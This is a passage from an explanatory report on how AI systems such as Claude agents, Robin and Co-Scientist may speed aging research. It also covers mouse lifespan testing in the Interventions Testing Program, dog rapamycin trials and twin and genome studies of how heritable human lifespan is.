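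The hit rates suggest that the model has learned something useful about proteins, although they come from different screens and aren't strictly comparable. The fiftyfold figure starts from a very low base, so it is less impressive than it sounds. If the share of converted cells rose fiftyfold from 0.1%, it would still be only 5%. OpenAI got a better result in cells from three donors over 50, where more than 30% began to show the markers within a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro, so replication by a laboratory with no stake in Retro would be especially useful.

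All these markers show that cells are becoming stem cells. That is useful for growing replacement tissue, but an aging treatment needs to turn a skin cell into a younger skin cell, and stem cells can form tumours in the body. A more powerful set of proteins might be harder to use safely.

One OpenAI result bears more directly on aging. The scientists damaged the DNA of skin cells with a chemotherapy drug, and cells given the new proteins had fewer DNA breaks afterwards than cells given the natural ones. The reported p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such differences, range from 0.01 to 0.04. That is modest evidence when a team makes several comparisons, and sudden damage from a drug only roughly resembles damage that builds up over decades.

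The new proteins sped up the biology itself. Late markers of conversion appeared by day ten, when cells given the natural proteins showed none. This is the best example so far of AI shortening a wait that no robot could shorten, and it did so by improving the molecule.

AI has since taken over more of the design work. Creating a small protein that binds to a chosen target used to take engineers months, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, and specialised AI tools had already cut this to days or weeks of expert labour. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models could run those tools by themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models beat human experts on some targets and used up to 12,500 hours of graphics processor time in a 48-hour session. That would cost about $31,000 at an assumed rental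 price of $2.50 an hour. Making and testing the proteins still took weeks. Adaptyv Bio, which tested them, calls Claude at least expert-level at operating design tools but says AI cannot yet solve all diseases.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

Two other systems generate ideas and analyse data, while people do the laboratory work. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse described one of them, Robin, in *Nature* in May 2026. Two of its AI agents search the scientific literature and a third analyses laboratory data. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people.

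Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested a first batch, and one compound worked well. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity to find out why, interpreted the result and proposed a second batch. The best drug in that batch was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from the idea of building Robin to a finished paper.

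Because ripasudil is already in use, a human trial could start sooner than one for a new molecule. But Robin's evidence comes from cells in a dish, and macular degeneration develops over years. A trial would have to follow patients long enough to see whether they kept more of their sight.

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, has produced the most direct result in aging research so far. The biologists Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg use it in their laboratory, where they switch thousands of genes on or off and record how cells respond. They are looking for changes that move cells in tissues such as skin, hair and muscle away from senescence, a damaged state linked to aging, and towards a more youthful state.

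Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging*, published in May 2026, describes how biologists used Co-Scientist to look for factors that might reverse aging. Co-Scientist searched tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 new genetic factors. Laboratory tests confirmed "a couple" of them, which moved cells into a younger state and improved how the cells worked. The biologists also used Co-Scientist to interpret the results of their large screens. Connecting such results to the existing literature can take a researcher up to six months, but Co-Scientist did it in a few days.

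If "a couple" means two, the hit rate was at most 10%. How good that is depends on how many genes would have worked if the biologists had chosen 20 themselves or drawn 20 at random, which DeepMind doesn't report. DeepMind also doesn't name the genes or give the size of their effects. "Younger" here describes the state of cells in a laboratory, and there is no evidence yet that the same genes would make an animal live longer.

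The time saved in analysis probably matters more. This laboratory can already test thousands of genes at once, so 20 more candidates add little to its throughput. Six months of reading between screens is a serious delay, and removing it shortens every later round too.

### The search by 950 agents

Anthropic formed a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced its first result in September. It had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. Biologists already use these enzymes as tools, including in some kinds of gene editing.

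About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching protein data. The data contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). While reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats next to a reverse transcriptase.

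Yoon and colleagues argue that this matters because ordinary search software finds only features someone specified in advance. Experts who read the sequences themselves can notice oddities they weren't looking for, but they can't read billions of sequences. If the agents can do that reading, they remove a bottleneck that faster computers alone never did.

The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and the row of repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, in which repeats separate the stored sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. At the end of October, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown, and nobody has shown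 that it can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the Copenhagen team had studied the same enzymes for four years. Mestre had kept unpublished drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that the search had more human guidance than Anthropic's description suggests.

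Outsiders can't settle the question while Mestre's work is unpublished. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin partly agrees with the sceptics, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the result "genuinely intriguing".

The dispute matters more for credit than for speed. If Claude found the pattern independently, its agents took less than a day to find something that specialists had also thought worth years of study. If experts steered the search, the 21 hours don't include their preparation, and less time was saved. Either way, the agents have completed only the first step. The later steps took biologists about 25 years with CRISPR. How long scientists take to find out what ART does will be a better test of Amodei's forecast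 than the 21 hours.

### Time and money in a faster cell laboratory

AI is lowering the cost of generating ideas much faster than the cost of testing them. According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), the search for ART used about 210 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the search would cost about $2,100. At McCarty's prices, the DNA for a thousand new proteins of 1,000 amino acids each would cost $300,000. Smith and colleagues also found that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of a robotic laboratory.

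The table uses published figures to estimate roughly how much AI could shorten one round of research on rejuvenating cells. The cloning time comes from McCarty, the reprogramming time from OpenAI's work with Retro, and the analysis time from Google DeepMind. The estimate assumes that redesigned proteins cut reprogramming to 12 days, by which time OpenAI reports numerous stem cell colonies.

| Part of one round | Before | With AI |
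|---|---|---|
| Cloning the DNA | 7 days | 7 days |
| Reprogramming the cells | 21 days | 12 days |
| Analysing the results | 182 days | 3 days |
| Total | 210 days | 22 days |

The round of experiments becomes almost ten times faster, which is the rate Amodei forecasts. Nearly all of the gain comes from cutting the analysis to three days, and DeepMind's figure of six months for the old analysis is at the slow end of the range. If the analysis used to take four weeks, the round would become only two and a half times faster. Any further speedup has to come from the cell work and the cloning.

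These systems cover the early part of aging research: reading the literature, choosing targets, designing molecules, testing cells and interpreting the results. None of the experiments described here followed an animal through its life or tested an aging drug in people. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of cell work followed by a three-year mouse study. Based on the figures in the table, AI would cut the project from 8.7 years to 3.6, of which the mouse study takes three.

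## Lifespan experiments in animals

A mouse lifespan study takes years because its main measurement is each animal's age at death, and most deaths come late. In the large study described in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), half of the untreated males died by 26 months and 90% by 35 months. Stopping at 26 months could mislead researchers, because a drug that prevents one disease of middle age may raise the median lifespan without slowing aging. They therefore also check whether treated mice are more likely than untreated mice to reach extreme old age.

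The table gives rough times for an experiment that follows animals from birth until nearly all of them have died.

| Animal | Time for one experiment | Successive experiments in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 4 weeks | About 130 |
| Fruit fly | About 3 months | About 40 |
| Turquoise killifish | About 6 months | About 20 |
| Mouse | 3 to 4 years | 2 or 3 |
| Dog | 10 to 15 years | None |
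| Rhesus monkey | Up to 40 years | None |

### The Interventions Testing Program

The National Institute on Aging, a US government agency, has run the Interventions Testing Program (ITP) since 2004. Each year researchers propose compounds, and laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas feed the selected ones to mice under the same protocol. The mice descend from four inbred strains and all differ genetically, so the results are unlikely to depend on a trait peculiar to one strain.

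In the 2021 cohort, about 150 males and 150 females received each compound from seven months of age, and about 300 mice of each sex served as untreated controls. Groups of this size give the ITP an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. Repeating each test at three sites guards against mistaking a chance result at one site for a real effect. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of 17α-estradiol, a weak relative of the hormone estrogen, which raised the median lifespan of males by 28% in Texas but by only 3% at the other two sites.

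The Nathan Shock Centers' *Call for Proposals for Compounds* set a February 2026 deadline for proposing compounds to test in mice that enter the Interventions Testing Program (ITP) in 2027. The ITP published results for its 2021 cohort in September 2025. On the same schedule, results for the 2027 cohort would appear in about 2031, more than five years after the proposal deadline.

Through its 2021 cohort, the ITP tested 66 compounds, 17 of which lengthened life in at least one sex. Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow* (2026) reports eleven more failures, which would put the success rate at 22%. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) gives a rate of about 15% for compounds at the first dose tried. Both rates are low for compounds that reviewers chose because earlier evidence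 looked promising. Most of the successes, including all three from 2021, worked only in males, and nobody knows why.

| Treatment | Change in median lifespan, males | Change in median lifespan, females |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | +23% | +26% |
| Acarbose | +22% | +5% |
| Canagliflozin | +14% | 0% |
| Metformin | +7% (not significant) | 0% |
| Rapamycin and metformin | +23% | +23% |
| 40% less food | +32% | +40% |
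| Snell dwarf mutation | +49% | +68% |

Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2025) collect most of these figures in *Discrimination of normal from slow-aging mice by plasma metabolomic and proteomic features*. The metformin results come from the 2016 paper. Rapamycin suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, while acarbose, canagliflozin and metformin treat diabetes.

Metformin has long been a favourite candidate for human aging trials, so its failure in mice matters. The 7% gain in males could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and the three sites found changes of 13%, −1% and 10%. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* reanalyses the data with a statistical test that gives more weight to early deaths, and finds a benefit from metformin and four other compounds. This result is a reason to test metformin again, but it is weak evidence by itself,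 because trying a new test on old data will sometimes show a benefit by chance.

None of these treatments comes close to doubling lifespan. The best drug treatment so far, rapamycin with acarbose, lengthened the lives of male mice by 29%. A proportional increase would extend a human life from 80 years to 103. Even the Snell dwarf mutation, which deprives mice of several hormones from birth, falls well short of doubling lifespan.

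About 80% of the ITP's mice die of cancer, so a drug might lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours. Rapamycin seems to do more than that. At 22 months, nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue damage were less common in treated mice than in controls. The difference was statistically significant for five of them, including damage to the heart, liver and tendons.

### From worms to monkeys

Some of the same genes affect aging even in distantly related species. Yeast and worms last shared an ancestor more than a billion years ago, but if a gene affects lifespan in one of them, its counterpart in the other is nearly five times as likely as other genes to affect lifespan too.

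Drugs carry over less reliably from worms to mice. Rapamycin lengthens life in both, but dichloroacetate, which lengthened life in worms and flies, had no significant effect on the mice in the ITP's 2021 cohort. Acarbose works by slowing digestion in a way that has no clear parallel in worms, so a worm experiment would probably miss its effect. Austad and his colleagues think there are too few data to estimate how often a drug that works in worms also works in mice. Results can differ even between strains of mice. *The goal of geroscience is life extension* cites one experiment in which metformin shortened males' lives by 13%, and another in which it lengthened the lives of females of a different strain by 38%.

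Calorie restriction, a diet with much less food but enough nutrients, has the broadest support for extending lifespan. *Does diet influence aging?* describes an analysis of 145 studies in 36 species, in which the diet reduced the risk of death by 60%. But two long studies of rhesus monkeys had conflicting results. The University of Wisconsin began one in 1989 with 76 monkeys, and those on the restricted diet died at about half the rate of the controls (a hazard ratio of 0.54). The National Institute on Aging began the other in 1987 with 121 monkeys and found no significant difference in survival.

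Mattison, Colman and colleagues (2017), in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys*, compared the two studies and found several possible reasons:

- Wisconsin's controls ate as much as they liked during the day and weighed almost a fifth more than typical captive monkeys. The institute measured out its controls' food, and most of them were of about average weight or lighter.
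- Sugar made up 45% of the carbohydrates in Wisconsin's diet and less than 7% in the institute's.
- Wisconsin started the diet only in adults. The institute started it at ages from 1 to 23, and some of the monkeys that began young died early.
- Endometriosis, a disease of the womb's lining, killed 12 of the 44 females that joined the institute's study young, compared with 2 of 30 females in Wisconsin.

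Mattison and colleagues conclude that the health benefits of calorie restriction extend to monkeys. The data also fit a weaker conclusion, that overeating shortens a monkey's life. Monkeys that entered the institute's study late in life, whether or not their diet was restricted, lived at least as long as Wisconsin's restricted monkeys. That comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the late entrants, because they had already survived to an advanced age.

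A better experimenter might have avoided much of this confusion by planning both studies with the same food and target weights. But the comparison appeared 28 years after the Wisconsin study began, and a corrected study would take about as long.

### Drug trials in pet dogs

Dogs age several times faster than people, share their homes and get many of the same diseases. The Dog Aging Project, a US research group that has collected data on more than 50,000 pet dogs, is testing rapamycin in a randomized trial called TRIAD. The trial enrols healthy dogs aged at least seven years and weighing 20 to 55 kg. The dogs take rapamycin or a placebo once a week, and the main outcome is how long they live.

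TRIAD had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and should run for about three years, according to the review *Bench to bedside*. As planned, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. It was still running in September 2026 and had not reported whether treated dogs live longer. Two shorter trials found no significant side effects. *A masked, placebo-controlled, randomized clinical trial evaluating safety* (Barnett, Wesselowski and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, which followed 17 dogs for six months.

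Loyal is developing several drugs to lengthen dogs' lives, including LOY-002, a pill for older dogs. In 2025 the FDA accepted that LOY-002 had a reasonable expectation of effectiveness. This is one requirement for conditional approval, which would let Loyal sell the drug while a longer trial continues. In April, Spooky (2026) still treated the benefit as an unproven claim in *Company Develops Drug That Allegedly Slows Biological Aging in Dogs*. In September, Austad and his colleagues wrote that companies were still seeking FDA approval for aging drugs for pets.

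By the common rule that one dog year equals seven human years, three years of TRIAD correspond to about 21 years of human aging. A clear benefit in dogs would therefore be much better evidence than one in mice, though the trial would still be testing a drug that scientists first found in 2009 to extend the lives of mice.

### Starting with old mice

TRIAD can finish in a few years because its dogs are already middle-aged when they join. Starting treatment later in life also shortens experiments in mice. To the surprise of the ITP's researchers, most of their successful drugs still lengthen life when treatment starts at 16 to 20 months, and rapamycin loses almost none of its benefit. Starting at 20 months instead of seven cuts the wait for 90% of untreated males to die from about 28 months to about 15.

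Old mice have to be raised before the experiment can begin, but a well-funded laboratory could always keep some in stock. Starting treatment late in a mouse's life also makes sense because the first people to take an aging drug would probably be middle-aged or older.

Starting treatment in older animals saves time but would miss treatments that work only early in life. Ames dwarf mice, which lack growth hormone, live more than 40% longer than normal mice, but six weeks of growth hormone injections soon after birth eliminate the gain. Late treatment can also cause harm that earlier treatment does not. Canagliflozin had no effect on the lifespan of female mice that took it throughout adult life, but it shortened the lives of those that started at 16 months.

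### A million worms, or many drugs in mice

Worms age about 50 times as fast as mice, and robots can now measure their lifespans cheaply. One project aims to test a million drugs and combinations in worms within a few years for less than $5 million. That is about $5 per test, compared with $100,000 to $300,000 for a lifespan study in mice. If 1% of the million treatments lengthened worms' lives, testing those 10,000 in mice would cost at least $1 billion, so researchers would need another way to choose among them.

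Testing in parallel works better in mice than these costs suggest, because the ITP's success rate is 22%. At that rate, a batch of ten unrelated compounds has a 92% chance of including at least one that lengthens life. Finding a drug that makes mice live somewhat longer is therefore no longer the main difficulty.

Improving on such a drug takes further rounds of testing. The ITP published its first results for rapamycin in 2009, for acarbose in 2014 and for the two together in 2022. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* reports that the combination extended lifespan more than rapamycin alone in males, but had no clear extra benefit in females. More money could shorten this kind of search. The 17 successful compounds make 136 pairs, and testing every pair at once would cost roughly $14 million to $41 million.

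AI could also help by choosing better compounds. Austad and his colleagues see no evidence yet that language models choose better than the experts who propose compounds to the ITP. They add that so few drugs are known to lengthen mouse lives that an AI system has little to learn from. The ITP could test this by letting an AI system choose one year's compounds, but on its current schedule the results would take about five years.

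### Twelve early indicators

Researchers could save more time if they could recognise slow aging in a young mouse. Aging clocks, like those Insilico used on its lung patients, estimate how much a body has already aged. Austad and his colleagues want a test that would show how fast an animal is aging from a single measurement.

Their paper proposes twelve such indicators. Earlier studies had compared ten kinds of slow-aging mice with ordinary ones. One kind ate a restricted diet, five carried different mutations and four took different drugs. The researchers looked for changes that these mice shared, even though the diet, mutations and drugs work in very different ways. They found, for example, more of a heat-producing protein in fat, less inflammation there, and more of two proteins that protect or help renew brain cells. However, one of the drugs, rapamycin, does not raise the heat-producing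 protein in white fat.

Nobody knows how soon the indicators change. In most of the experiments, researchers began treating the mice at four months of age and examined them eight months later. If eight months is enough, a test would need only 10 to 20 mice of each sex, take about a quarter as long as a lifespan study, and cost a twentieth as much. Much shorter tests may not work. *LivAge*, which describes an aging clock for mice, reports no detectable change after two months of calorie restriction and only a statistically uncertain change after eight.

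An indicator is useful only if it can identify effective drugs that were not used to find it. There is little evidence that the twelve indicators can do this. The closest evidence comes from a diet low in the amino acid isoleucine, which was not among the original ten treatments. The diet lengthens mouse lives and changed some of the same pathways.

Badenoch and colleagues tried a stricter test with blood samples from 12-month-old mice. They labelled each mouse with the published lifespan gain for its treatment, trained a machine learning model on untreated mice and mice from four treatment groups, and then used it to score mice on a fifth treatment left out of training. They repeated this with each of the five treatments left out in turn, and in males the model always scored the left-out treatment higher than the controls. A follow-up study, *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity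 interventions converge on ergothioneine* (Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues, 2026), used blood and six other tissues. Its models for males detected the left-out treatment in 33 of 35 comparisons.

But all five treatments lengthen the lives of males, so a model that recognised mice on any drug or unusual diet would also pass. The results in females make this a serious concern. The models identified canagliflozin in six of the seven tissues and 17α-estradiol in three, though neither drug lengthens females' lives. They identified rapamycin, which does lengthen females' lives, in only two tissues, and acarbose and calorie restriction in one each. The researchers suggest that the ineffective drugs may have real benefits that toxic effects in females cancel out. Even if so, a model that doesn't detect the toxic effects can't reliably predict which drugs lengthen life.

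The researchers are now comparing effective drugs with ineffective ones. This should be quick, because the ITP has already identified dozens of ineffective compounds, and a new batch of mice needs only eight months of treatment. Suppose the indicators passed 80% of effective drugs and 20% of ineffective ones. If 15% of the candidates were effective to begin with, 41% of those that passed would be effective.

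### What a better experimenter can't shorten

Researchers have to check an indicator, like any surrogate endpoint, against lifespan or later health in the same species. For mice, the ITP has already completed most of the lifespan studies this requires. For people, Austad and his colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults at age 55 or 60 and again ten years later, then looking for substances in the first sample that predict how fast each person aged. Stored blood from older studies could avoid much of the ten-year wait, but it can't show the effects of taking a newly invented drug for ten years.

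Researchers could detect the effect of a very effective drug sooner. If a drug doubled the lifespan of male mice, the benefit would be clear by 26 months, when half the controls had died and nearly all the treated mice were still alive. Confirming that lifespan had doubled would take longer than an ordinary study, because the treated males would be almost six years old before 90% of them had died. Rhesus monkeys in captivity have a median lifespan of about 26 years, so half of those on an equally effective drug would still be alive at 52.

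## Twin, family and genome studies of how long people live

Genetic studies of lifespan avoid the wait that slows animal experiments, because they can use data on people who have already died. Birth registers, family trees and DNA collections cover millions of complete or nearly complete lives. Researchers use them to estimate how much of the variation in lifespan is associated with genetic differences, and to look for the genes responsible. Such genes might lead them to targets for aging drugs.

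### Estimating heritability from twins

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. Let A be the share of variation due to genes and C the share due to the home. The lifespans of identical twins should then have a correlation of A + C, and those of fraternal twins a correlation of A/2 + C. Subtracting one from the other removes C and leaves A/2, so researchers double the difference. This is Falconer's formula:

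heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Herskind, McGue and colleagues (*The heritability of human longevity*, 1996) followed 2,872 pairs of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1900 until almost all had died. Among men born from 1881 to 1890, the correlation in lifespan was 0.223 for identical twins and 0.111 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of about 22%.

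The formula is erratic in small groups. For women born from 1870 to 1880, the correlations were 0.313 for identical twins and 0.019 for fraternal twins, which gives 59%. That can't be right, because identical twins share every genetic effect and their correlation would then be at least 0.59. Herskind's team therefore fitted one model to all the groups. They estimated 26% for men and 23% for women, and found no sign that the childhood home mattered. Most twin studies give 20 to 25%, although a larger Swedish one gave 35%.

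At a heritability of 22%, identical twins still have very different lifespans. The men's ages at death had a standard deviation of about 16 years. If those ages followed a bell curve, identical twins would die about 16 years apart on average, compared with 18 years for two unrelated men.

### Family trees and in-laws

Family trees contain far more deaths than twin registers do. For *Quantitative analysis of population-scale family trees with millions of relatives*, Kaplanis, Gordon and colleagues (2018) downloaded 86 million public profiles from the genealogy website Geni.com. They compared lifespans in more than three million pairs of relatives, from siblings to fourth cousins, and measured how fast the resemblance faded as relatives shared less DNA. They estimated the heritability of lifespan at about 16% and concluded that scientists should lower their expectations of predicting lifespan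 from DNA and finding the genes behind it.

The 16% that Kaplanis's team found is closer to the twin studies' estimates than it looks, because it covers only genetic effects that add together. The team found about another 4% from dominance, in which the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Identical twins share all of the dominance effects and fraternal twins only a quarter, so Falconer's formula counts them one and a half times, as about 6%. Adding that to the 16% gives 22%, the same as for the Danish men.

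Calico, a company that studies aging, and the genealogy company Ancestry produced a lower estimate. Ruby, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Estimates of the Heritability of Human Longevity Are Substantially Inflated due to Assortative Mating*, used family trees covering more than 400 million people. They first estimated heritability at the usual 15 to 30%. According to Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, Graham Ruby then compared cousins-in-law, who share no recent ancestors and usually don't share a household, and found that their lifespans correlated almost as closely as those of blood relatives.

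The team's explanation is assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves. Suppose wealth lengthens life, families pass wealth down, and rich people marry each other. A woman's lifespan will then resemble that of her husband's cousin, though no shared gene is involved. Ruby's team used the correlations between in-laws to estimate how closely partners matched on whatever affects lifespan. After correcting for this, they estimated heritability at no more than 7%.

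Ruby's correction is a serious problem for estimates from family trees but much less of one for twin estimates, because identical and fraternal twins share their parents' wealth equally and Falconer's subtraction already removes its effect. Family-tree estimates also vary widely with the relatives included. *Estimating variance components in population scale family trees* analysed Geni data and produced estimates from 23% to 54%. The highest came from distant relatives alone, and the researchers suspected that shared environments had inflated them.

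### Removing accidents and infections

In January 2026, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel more than doubled the usual twin estimate of the heritability of lifespan. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50% when confounding factors are addressed* that earlier studies counted too many deaths that had little to do with aging. If one identical twin dies of typhoid at 25 and the other of heart failure at 80, the pair looks like evidence against genetic influence on aging but provides almost none.

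They call deaths from accidents, violence and infections extrinsic, and deaths from processes inside the body intrinsic. By their estimate, extrinsic causes killed about 4 in 1,000 of the Danish twins each year. At that rate, with no other causes of death, 21% of 15-year-olds would die before 75, and 38% of twin pairs would lose at least one twin by that age.

The old registers rarely say why people died, so the team couldn't simply leave these deaths out. They simulated twins in four steps:

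1. They fitted a mortality model to national death rates for people born in the same years as the twins. The model adds a constant yearly risk, which stands for extrinsic deaths, to an intrinsic risk that rises with age.
2. They gave both members of each simulated identical pair the same intrinsic risk. It varied between pairs along a bell curve, and they chose a width for the curve that made the simulated lifespans correlate as closely as the real ones.
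3. They gave fraternal twins intrinsic risks that were similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.5.
4. They set the constant risk to zero, left everything else alone, simulated both kinds of twins again and applied Falconer's formula.

For the Danish twins, the correlation between identical twins rose from 0.23 to 0.50. The team repeated the analysis with two models. One treats aging as damage that the body becomes too slow to clear, and the other is a flexible curve that fits death rates well.

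| Twins | Extrinsic deaths per 1,000 a year | Heritability from real deaths | No extrinsic deaths, damage model | No extrinsic deaths, curve model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, born 1870–1900 | 4.0 | 23% | 57% | 47% |
| Swedish, born 1886–1925 | 2.8 | 35% | 56% | 56% |
| Swedish, born 1900–1935 | 1.5 | 33% | 53% | 47% |

The average is 55%, with a standard error of one percentage point, and includes a similar calculation for the siblings of Americans who lived to 100. That standard error greatly understates the real uncertainty, since the two models differ by ten points on the same Danish twins.

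The team could check its theory against real deaths in the youngest Swedish twins, who came from a study that included 521 pairs raised apart. Both members of every pair had lived to at least 61. Heritability was about the same for twins raised apart as for twins raised together, so identical twins' similar lifespans don't seem to come from being brought up alike. The team then divided the pairs into three groups by year of birth. From the oldest group to the youngest, extrinsic mortality fell by a factor of three and uncorrected heritability roughly doubled, as the theory predicts.

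It is the best evidence in the paper, but the three groups are small and other studies found no such trend. Heritability stayed constant across the three decades in which the Danish twins were born, and Kaplanis's team saw no change over time in their family trees. Herskind's team describes an earlier study of American veterans that left out deaths from injuries, which hardly changed its estimate. Infections probably killed more people than injuries in the old cohorts, so the veteran study is only a partial test.

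Laboratory mice are another rough check, because they live almost without accidents and infections. Even so, the heritability of their lifespan evidently isn't always high. Shenhar's team cites 38 to 55% in crossbred wild mice kept in a laboratory, but *Genetic correlation-guided mega-analysis of DO mice provides mechanistic insight and candidate genes* reports only 11 to 24% in three studies of another genetically mixed population. In *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*, 29 regions of the mouse genome together account for 20 to 50% of the variation, depending on sex and age.

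### The dispute over 55%

The blogger dynomight, in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, calls the model used by Shenhar's team clever but objects to their paper's title. Dynomight argues that heritability describes a real population, where some people die in car crashes, so calculating it for simulated people who never do changes the definition. Shenhar's team describes this as removing a confounding factor. Their curves give a heritability of 35 to 45% at an extrinsic death rate of about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly today's rate, so dynomight would have put 40% in the title.

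The demographer Tim Riffe points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Human life expectancy is more hereditary than previously thought* that "extrinsic" in the model means a background risk that is the same at every age, whereas demographers usually mean deaths from outside causes, which vary greatly with age and social conditions. Joris Deelen, one of Shenhar's co-authors, says in Live Science's *Lifespan may be 50% heritable, study suggests* that the line between extrinsic and intrinsic deaths isn't always clear, and that the ideal data, with a known cause for every death, don't exist.

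An April 2026 preprint, *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, finds a flaw in the second step of the method. People may inherit weak defences against infection. If two identical twins both die young of pneumonia for that reason, the model can only attribute the resemblance to shared genes for fast aging. It therefore overestimates both the spread in intrinsic risk and the heritability. In the preprint's simulations, the overestimate of heritability averages about nine percentage points and ranges from 3 to 19. Subtracting nine points from the 55% estimate leaves 46%.

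Much of this error seems avoidable. The preprint reports that matching only the correlation between identical twins, as Shenhar's team did, overstates the spread by 21%, while fitting the same model to the full set of lifespans overstates it by 3%.

Shenhar's team has apparently not replied in print, but their original paper tested two related cases. When they let extrinsic risk rise with age in line with each person's rate of aging, the estimate changed by less than one point. They also found that inherited differences in extrinsic risk could not produce the observed correlations without inherited differences in aging. Neither test covers people who age slowly but have poor defences against infection, so the preprint's objection still needs an answer.

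The high and low heritability estimates partly measure different things. In 1995, Anatoli Yashin and Ivan Iachine had already used the Danish register to estimate that frailty, a person's underlying risk of death, was about 50% heritable. Age at death is less heritable because two people with the same risk can die decades apart by chance. Estimates near 50% for frailty and near 25% for age at death can therefore both be right.

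### Searching the genome

Neither figure identifies specific genes. To find them, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which reads the DNA of many people at places where it commonly differs by one letter and tests whether each difference is associated with longer life. Because they run so many tests, they accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than about once in 20 million tests.

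Most people in DNA collections are still alive, so researchers use their parents' ages at death. Because a parent passes on only half of their genes to a child, researchers double the effect they measure. Larger studies have found more regions of the genome linked to lifespan. *Human longevity is influenced by many genetic variants* found one region using data from 75,244 participants. *Variants near CHRNA3/5 and APOE have age- and sex-related effects on human lifespan* found two using 272,081 parental lifespans, and *Genome-wide meta-analysis associates HLA-DQA1/DRB1 and LPA and lifestyle factors with human longevity* found four using 586,626.

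The largest such study, *Genomics of 1 million parent lifespans implicates novel pathways and common diseases* (2019), used the lifespans of 1,012,240 parents and found twelve genetic regions associated with lifespan. The table gives the four with the largest effects and the one with the smallest.

| Region | Share of gene copies that are the longer-lived version | Years of life per copy | Main link |
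|---|---|---|---|
| APOE | 85% | 1.06 | Dementia, heart disease |
| LPA | 92% | 0.76 | Heart disease |
| HLA-DQA1 | 7% | 0.56 | Autoimmune disease |
| CHRNA3/5 | 65% | 0.44 | Smoking |
| HTT | 39% | 0.23 | Unclear |

The CHRNA3/5 region contains genes for nicotine receptors, and its harmful version is associated with heavier smoking and lung cancer. A drug company would learn little from it beyond the known harm of smoking. Most of the other regions are also linked to particular diseases. *A minimal three-arm oral regimen for healthspan* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that common variants affect lifespan more by protecting against those diseases than by slowing aging in general.

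Deelen, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies identifies multiple longevity genes*, looked instead at survival to extreme age. They compared 11,262 people who had outlived 90% of their generation with 25,483 people who had died, or were last contacted, at much younger ages. One copy of ε4, the harmful version of the APOE gene, multiplied the odds of reaching that extreme age by 0.60, which would lower a 10% chance to about 6%. Another version, ε2, multiplied the odds by 1.28. Both effects were stronger in the 3,484 people who had outlived 99% of their generation. Only the APOE findings replicated in independent groups.

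The evidence for FOXO3, the other gene that researchers often call confirmed, is much weaker than the evidence for APOE. The study of a million parents found some support for FOXO3, but the study of 75,244 participants found none. *From Longevity Genetics to Precision Interventions*, a 2026 review, nonetheless lists FOXO3 and APOE as the most consistently supported genes.

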